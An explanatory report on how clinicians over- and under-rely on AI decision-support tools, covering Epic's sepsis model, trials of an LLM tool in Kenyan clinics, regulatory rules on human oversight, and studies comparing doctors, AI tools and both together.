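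When a doctor answers first and then consults a chatbot, her opinion can influence the tool. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined what happens when clinicians share their assessment with an LLM. A doctor who types "I think this is gout" may get back a well-argued case for gout and mistake it for independent confirmation. She can avoid this by writing her diagnosis where the LLM can't see it and asking for a separate analysis. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a related suggestion from the skin study, which is to have the tool respond to the doctor's first answer by pointing out other conditions to consider.

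Having doctors answer before they see the tool's output is also the only one of these remedies that directly addresses errors of omission. If the tool misses a cancer, there is no mark for it to explain or flag with a red light, but a radiologist who has already searched the whole image has had a chance to find it. This protection depends on a real search, and a hurried doctor who must enter something before the software responds can type the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Single-session experiments can't show how often that would happen after a year.

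## When doctors ignore alerts and reject correct advice

Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, was the more common mistake among the dermatologists in Chanda's study. They had to read the tool's answer and rate its sources before deciding. On a ward, by contrast, advice often comes as an unrequested alert, after many false alarms.

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings because there are many and most are false or unimportant. It is one cause of under-reliance, along with overconfidence and lack of time.

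### Good and bad reasons to dismiss an alert

Suppose a sepsis alert appears for a woman who had surgery yesterday. A doctor reads it, examines her, finds that steroids explain her high white-cell count and dismisses the alert. This is a justified override because the doctor considered the advice and had good reason to reject it. A colleague might read the same alert and dismiss it despite her falling blood pressure, because he decided an hour ago that she was fine. If she has sepsis, he has under-relied on the tool. A nurse who closes the alert unread because the last fifteen were false has alert fatigue.

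The hospital's software records the same click for each dismissal. If the woman is well, every dismissal was correct, even the one by the nurse who never read the alert. If the woman has sepsis, the doctor who examined her still acted reasonably on the information she had, but a study that scores only the result would count the doctor's decision as under-reliance. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show that staff are careless.

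Some overrides are correct. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an early version of a tool that warned clinicians in Kenyan clinics when a child's blood-pressure reading was missing. The clinics don't routinely take children's blood pressure, so clinicians had good reason to ignore the warning. A doctor may also act on an alert she doubts because she fears blame for overriding it, which the section on blame covers.

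### Twenty alerts in a row

In the earlier example where 2% of patients are ill, 16 of the tool's 114 flags are correct, or 14%. A nurse who assumes that any one flag is false will be right 86% of the time. But if she closes 20 flags unread, there is a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) that at least one was for a patient who was ill.

A nurse may not learn from her own experience that ignoring flags is dangerous. If 86% of flags are false, the first ten would all be false for about one nurse in five (0.86¹⁰ = 22%). A nurse also might never hear what happened to a patient who moved to another ward.

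A flag that is probably false can still be worth checking. The test is whether:

positive predictive value × benefit of catching a true case > cost of checking one flag

If each check takes ten minutes (an invented figure), the nurse spends 19 hours on the 114 flags, or 71 minutes for each ill patient she finds. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality, so the 71 minutes seems worthwhile. It seems less worthwhile if she has to take that time from other sick patients. The time is wasted if the doctor has already started antibiotics, because a correct alert then gives the staff no new information.

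### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the health-record company, released a sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model used the data in a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and each chose the score that would trigger an alert.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted.

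| Michigan, December 2018 to October 2019 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all stays) |
| Model flagged the patient | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Patient had sepsis and the model flagged it | 843 (sensitivity 33%) |
| Patient had sepsis and the model missed it | 1,709 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging nearly one in five patients overall. Staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors had also treated most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis in good time without needing the model. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 flagged stays. A Michigan doctor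 would have had a sound reason to ignore each alert, but those 183 were the patients the model was meant to help.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 that Singh's team found. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

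Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would also have missed more cases, and it already missed two-thirds of them at the low cut-off.

The original sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before a patient's tests or treatment.

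Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the original at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so its predictions don't just reflect what clinicians already suspect.

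With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Based on those figures, the new version would flag about 19% of patients at Michigan, about the same share as in 2021, but catch 60% of cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the improvement may be somewhat larger or smaller.

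Staff still have to deal with many false alarms. The model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger it repeatedly. A hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

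### Why a tool can fail in the next hospital

Outside tests of Epic's original model have produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same problem in several of the company's other prediction tools, which did worse and varied more in outside tests than in Epic's own reports. The second sepsis model also varied, even though all four health systems had trained it on their own patients:

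| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Differences between patients explain part of this. A fast pulse and a high white-cell count stand out in someone who was recently healthy, but they are common in people with cancer or several chronic illnesses, even without sepsis. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The original model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients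 had cancer or several conditions at once.

Patients can differ as much between wards as between hospitals. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical measurements tested were associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive care unit, where nearly everyone has abnormal results.

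The right cut-off also differs between hospitals. A cut-off of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more patients using Emory's cut-off, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms using Michigan's. MetroHealth had the best specificity of the four but not the best predictive value, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

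Billing habits also vary between hospitals and even between departments, so a model trained on billing codes from one place may have learned habits that don't apply in another. Even with agreed clinical criteria, researchers have to choose among several definitions of sepsis, and their choice affects the model's measured accuracy.

How soon the second model can be used depends on how fast a hospital gets blood counts back, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour without one. About 10% of the patients with sepsis at Emory and 30% at Michigan met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them beforehand. The study left these patients out of its accuracy figures, so the model's real coverage at Michigan was lower than 60%.

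A hospital can discover most of this by testing the tool on its own patients, preferably before clinicians see the alerts. The test is less reliable once they do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to do both could look correct even if it was wrong. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed level after they started using the new model, which suggests this effect was small.

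### A randomised trial in Kenyan primary care

False alarms are a weaker reason to ignore a tool when its advice is nearly always sound. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one such tool in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult.

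The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means no concerns, yellow a minor issue and red a critical one. The check runs automatically, and the officer can ignore the result.

Agweyu's team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The team enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

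Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it.

### How raw and adjusted results can disagree

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The raw odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. But the share of patients whose officer had the tool varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline.

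This can reverse a result. In an invented example, Clinic A treats sicker patients than Clinic B, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both.

| Failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,200 (2.75%) | 36 of 1,400 (2.57%) |

The tool looks harmful in the combined totals because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Differences between clinical officers can also distort the totals, because there were only about 100 failures and a few officers with many difficult patients can shift a number that small.

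Something like this probably happened in the trial, where the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate in absolute terms is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the group with the tool had more failures in the raw count. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. One of them,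 Bilal Mateen, told the broadcaster that a clear answer would take about 139,000 people.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes more highly when clinical officers had the AI tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

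The trial found no clear difference in more specific measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. The panel linked no deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

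### One thousand red alerts

The same panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged 918 of them (91.8%) safe and appropriate, either definitely or mostly. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases (19.5%). The trial's flow chart breaks the responses down by the quality of the advice:

| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | All |
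|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel judged that 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. In 487 of these, the officer followed the advice only in part. In 214 the officer did not follow it at all, and in 15 the officer followed it fully. So most of the 71.6% were cases where officers did some of what the tool advised. An officer who corrected a drug but didn't order a recommended test would probably fall into this group.

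Even so, officers rejected 206 of the 918 pieces of good advice outright, or 22%. So few suggestions were unsafe that officers had no good reason to dismiss the advice as usually wrong. But safe and appropriate advice isn't always worth an interruption. An officer with a full waiting room may skip a harmless reminder to record one more detail of a patient's history. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and that they are seldom wrong. One helpful recommendation was a yellow prompt to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

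The officers did show some ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe suggestions, or 40%, compared with 22% of the good ones. They may have had reasons for rejecting good advice that weren't in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for another test.

### The earlier study by Penda Health and OpenAI

An earlier study in the same clinics, which ended four days before the trial began, had a much more favourable main result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

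At first, clinicians largely ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response on some part of the visit was still red. It also ran the tool silently for the comparison group to record the alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did.

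Penda then changed both the software and the way it managed staff. It sped up the responses, which had been arriving too late. It also loosened the rules on incomplete patient histories, which had been causing too many red alerts. Respected colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool, and each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues' rates. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

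Some clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but not in the comparison group. But the clinicians who left the most visits in red had lost some of their early progress by the end.

Penda assigned clinicians to the two groups at random, which reduces the risk of an unfair comparison. The larger problem is that the physicians rated notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the notes, so it could improve the ratings without changing the patient's care. The raters also agreed only modestly with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Because the AI group received coaching as well as the tool, the study can't isolate the tool's effect. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

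The study provides little evidence of how the AI affected patients' health. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their headlines suggest. Both found better notes but no clear benefit to patients. The trial added no new incentives for officers to use the tool, which may have weakened the tool's effect. If officers who had learned from the tool during the earlier study then worked without it in the trial, this would have further narrowed the gap between results with and without the tool.

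### Is rejecting correct advice the commoner mistake?

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), argue that failing to take correct advice, which they call "disuse", is a more common and more serious problem than following wrong advice. They combined the results of six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and videos of the gut. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

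When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their first answer 72% of the time. If the advice was right and their answer was wrong, the odds of keeping the answer were roughly twice the odds of changing it. If their answer was right and the advice was wrong, the odds of changing it were about a fifth of the odds of keeping it. The paper's text and table give slightly different pooled figures, but both support the same conclusion.

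The design favours that conclusion, because participants had to commit to an answer first. The pattern also didn't hold for seven orthopaedic specialists in the X-ray study, who switched in 44% of disagreements and accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues, who cite the paper, say only that disuse is more prevalent "in some settings".

Cabitza's team also report that only 28% of decisions showed "appropriate reliance", but their definition is unusually strict. When the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor becomes more confident, which is impossible for a doctor who was already certain.

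The number of mistakes doctors make in responding to a tool's advice depends heavily on the tool's accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and makes her errors independently of the tool's. She rejects a third of the advice that would correct her errors and accepts a third of the advice that would make her wrong. If the tool is right 80% of the time, she rejects correct advice about 7 times and accepts wrong advice 5 times. If it is right 95% of the time, the figures are about 8 and 1. Rejecting correct advice therefore accounts for a larger share of mistakes as tools improve, even if doctors don't become more stubborn.

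The Kenyan alerts show the same thing in real care. Clinical officers rejected good advice outright in 206 of 918 cases and fully followed unsafe advice in 9 of 42. Under-reliance was far more common by count, but the rates were similar, at 22% and 21%. The officers acted at least partly on 25 of the 42 unsafe suggestions, or 60%. Some may have followed only the harmless part of a suggestion, and 42 is a small number, but the officers don't look especially resistant to bad advice.

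Efforts to make clinicians accept more alerts could make that worse. Penda's rankings rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, and the quickest way to clear one is to follow its suggestion. That usually helps when over 90% of suggestions are sound, but with a tool like Epic's original sepsis model, the same rankings would have pushed doctors to investigate or treat many patients who did not have sepsis.

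## Whether a doctor's final say makes care safer

Clinicians have the final say when a tool advises them but they must make or approve the decision. The Kenyan clinical officers had it because they could ignore a red alert. A radiologist has it when signing the report on a scan that a program has already marked. Lawmakers and hospitals often treat the clinician's final say as the main protection against a tool's mistakes.

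### The argument and the rules built on it

The argument for final say has four premises:

1. The doctor has time to check the tool's advice.
2. The doctor can tell good advice from bad.
3. The doctor is free to disagree.
4. The doctor adds something the tool lacks, such as a look at the patient.

If all four are true, a doctor using a tool should do less harm than the tool alone, but the argument can fail if even one is false. Even with an hour to check, a doctor will approve a wrong dose if she doesn't know the right one. If she does know it, she may still miss the mistake when she has only ten seconds.

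Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on this argument. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias and requires makers to help users stay aware of it. Under a separate article, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

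These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as software that triages emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including most medical devices.

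In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from the FDA's rules on medical devices. The agency's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which products qualify. The software must advise clinicians rather than patients and must not analyse scans or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let clinicians review the basis of its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software for urgent decisions generally fails that condition because clinicians have no time for a review. Since the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

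An exempt product can go on sale without the FDA checking its accuracy, but a program that screens eyes with no doctor present has to pass that check first. A supervised tool may therefore have weaker evidence behind it than an unsupervised one. This difference makes sense only if doctors catch mistakes by reviewing the basis of the advice. The dermatologists in Chanda's study could read CORA's sources, but they usually followed wrong advice when a source seemed to support it.

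Article 14 has a similar gap. It requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it doesn't require evidence that those people catch the systems' mistakes, and it sets no minimum time for each decision.

### An hour a day for checking

Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day in ten-minute visits and gets one piece of AI advice about each. The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gives a rough idea of how long she would need to use that advice properly. It randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written treatment cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about 119 seconds longer per case. The extra time includes typing questions and reading answers as well as checking them.

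Over a day, the extra time is 30 × 119 seconds, or about an hour. The doctor would have to see five fewer patients, work an hour longer or take two minutes from each visit.

The Kenyan trial gives a rough idea of what that hour of checking might achieve. Reviewers there judged 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe, and clinical officers rejected 17 of the 42. At those rates, the doctor's 30 pieces of advice a day would include about 1.3 unsafe ones, and she would reject one every two days. She would also reject about six pieces of good advice a day. Spending two hours on checking for each unsafe suggestion she rejects is worthwhile if the suggestion would have killed someone, but not if it would only have led to a slightly less effective skin cream.

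She could save time by checking only the advice that would change the patient's treatment. If that were one visit in five, her checking time would fall to 12 minutes a day. But she would then miss the errors that agree with her own plan, which she is least likely to find without help.

### How good a doctor's veto has to be

A doctor with the final say can correct the tool's wrong answers, but she can also spoil its right ones. The result depends on three numbers:

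accuracy with final say = tool's accuracy × (1 − share of right answers spoiled) + (1 − tool's accuracy) × share of wrong answers corrected

The doctor improves on the tool alone only if:

share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers spoiled > tool's accuracy ÷ (1 − tool's accuracy)

The condition gets harder to meet as tools improve:

| Tool's accuracy | How many times as readily the doctor must correct wrong answers as spoil right ones |
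|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

CORA was right on 644 decisions, but Chanda's doctors finished with a wrong answer on 67 of them (10.4%). They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (33.7%). They were therefore about 3.2 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, short of the 7 times needed for their corrections to offset the errors they introduced. The earlier trials with planted errors suggest that many doctors would struggle to do much better.

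The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is unfair to the doctor. If the 31 mistakes that Chanda's doctors corrected had been at least 2.2 times as harmful, on average, as the 67 they introduced, their final say would have reduced total harm even though it lowered accuracy. A veto is most valuable where the tool's rare mistakes are dangerous and a doctor's needless objections cause little trouble, as when a pharmacist can query a possible tenfold overdose with one phone call.

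A doctor must also feel free to use her veto. Fear of blame, which a later section covers, can discourage her, and so can performance targets such as Penda's rankings. When software sorts scans by urgency, she may not get the chance to object, because she doesn't know that a scan is waiting.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Whether a doctor adds anything depends on what she can observe. At the bedside, she can see how ill the patient looks and press on his abdomen, but if she works from the same record as the tool, she can offer only a second interpretation of it.

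*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors each suggested diagnoses for three points in the patient's stay, using only what was in the record by then. Two other doctors graded the suggestions without being told the source, and for most suggestions they could not tell whether it was o1 or a doctor.

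| Patients with an exact or very close diagnosis, of 76 | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model was ahead of the better doctor by nine patients on arrival and by two on admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stressed that the model had worked with the messy data of a real emergency department. Written exam questions are much tidier, so this result is better evidence of diagnostic ability than a perfect score on MedQA.

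The study by Brodeur and colleagues is weaker evidence against giving doctors the final say. Its two doctors did not meet the patients, so they could not contribute most of what a doctor could add. The model also benefited from doctors' work, because by the later stages the record included what the treating staff had noticed and which tests they had ordered. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and who can go home. On a separate set of teaching cases, an earlier version of the model named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than doctors named.

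No doctor in the study used the model, so the study can't show whether a doctor and the model together would have done better than either alone. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that the researchers called for controlled trials to find out how best to use the technology.

### Doctors with a tool against either alone

The best-known trial of doctors working with an AI tool is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −4 to 8, which is compatible with a modest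 benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

That 92% comes from three GPT-4 answers to each of only six cases. Sánchez notes that the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors with ordinary resources was 2 to 30 points. Goh's team suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

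Other trials allow the same three-way comparison. The cases and scoring methods differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| | Doctors without the tool | Doctors with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, treatment (GPT-4) | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology (CORA) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
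| ALLIANCE, rheumatology (Prof. Valmed) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Doctors with an AI tool sometimes scored higher than doctors without one, but they did not outscore the tool alone in any of these trials. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview alone scored 89% on the treatment cases, more than twice the score of doctors using GPT-4. None of the doctors in that comparison had o1-preview, and they would presumably have scored higher with a stronger tool.

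The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. In the trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed complex rheumatology cases (diseases of the joints and immune system). Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the doctors first answered unaided and then consulted either Prof. Valmed or their usual search tools. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual tools. Doctors using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206 seconds.

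Both groups made mistakes at about the same rate per case, so Yesil Science is too harsh in concluding that such a tool merely speeds up confident mistakes. A doctor who saves 112 seconds can also use them to examine the patient. But she saves that time only on cases she would otherwise have looked up, and the researchers did find signs of over-reliance.

More worryingly, Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. The doctors had some knowledge of their own, so they would have beaten the software if they had kept their own right answers and adopted its right ones. Instead they matched its score, as they would have by copying its answers. The match may be a coincidence, but it is no evidence that their judgement added anything.

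In another rheumatology trial, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that medical students with an LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone. The students with the LLM took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it. The ALLIANCE doctors, who were not more accurate than their tool, finished in less than half the usual time. The two trials used different tools and participants, so time may not explain the difference. If it does, a hospital that buys a tool to speed up its doctors may lose the benefit of having them check it.

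A better way for doctors and AI to work together might also help. Partly in response to Goh's result, *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate on a diagnosis. In this trial, described earlier for its comparison of first and second opinions, the doctors using it still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Jackson and colleagues' review of 45 studies found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI, as well as experience and explanations, affected whether they accepted its advice. Two patients with the same illness and the same tool might therefore get different protection because their doctors feel differently about AI. Jackson's team recommends aiming for trust only where the advice deserves it, rather than more trust in general.

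### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The system decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its plan as results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In an earlier version, one LLM played five doctors. The first ranked the likely diseases, the second picked tests to distinguish between them, the third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth argued for cheaper tests, and the fifth checked the others' work for consistency.

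In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. An LLM called the "gatekeeper" holds the full case and releases a finding only when asked for it. If asked for a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Another LLM grades the final diagnosis against the published one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems.

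In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO solved 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians in the comparison were at a disadvantage because they worked alone and, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, were generalists rather than specialists working together. A hospital would send most of these patients to specialists. The 2025 version of the study had physicians solving 20% of cases and described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate. When physicians could look things up, as they do at work, MAI-DxO was only a little over twice as accurate. That lead is still large, and the emergency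 cases suggest that it isn't limited to rare conditions.

Some of MAI-DxO's advantage was in choosing tests. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 without the orchestrator solved 78.6% of cases at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With the orchestrator, it solved 79.9% at $2,397 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. These estimates apply one US health system's prices to simulated tests. They don't include the harm to a real patient from an unnecessary biopsy or the two-week wait for its result.

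Like the Boston study, this one compares doctors with the tool but doesn't test them together. With MAI-DxO at 83% accuracy, a doctor with the final say would improve on it only if the share of its wrong answers she corrected was more than about five times the share of its right answers she changed to wrong ones. Recognising a rare disease once someone has named it is easier than thinking of it, so even a generalist who solves 36% of such cases might manage that. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The study will replace the gatekeeper with real patients, who forget things and misunderstand questions, but it won't measure what a doctor's approval adds.

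### One reader or two

A hospital can divide cases between doctors and AI instead of having them share every decision, so that doctors spend more time on the cases where they are most useful. Breast screening suits this approach. In Germany, as in many other countries, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. They read hundreds of images a week, nearly all normal, and screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

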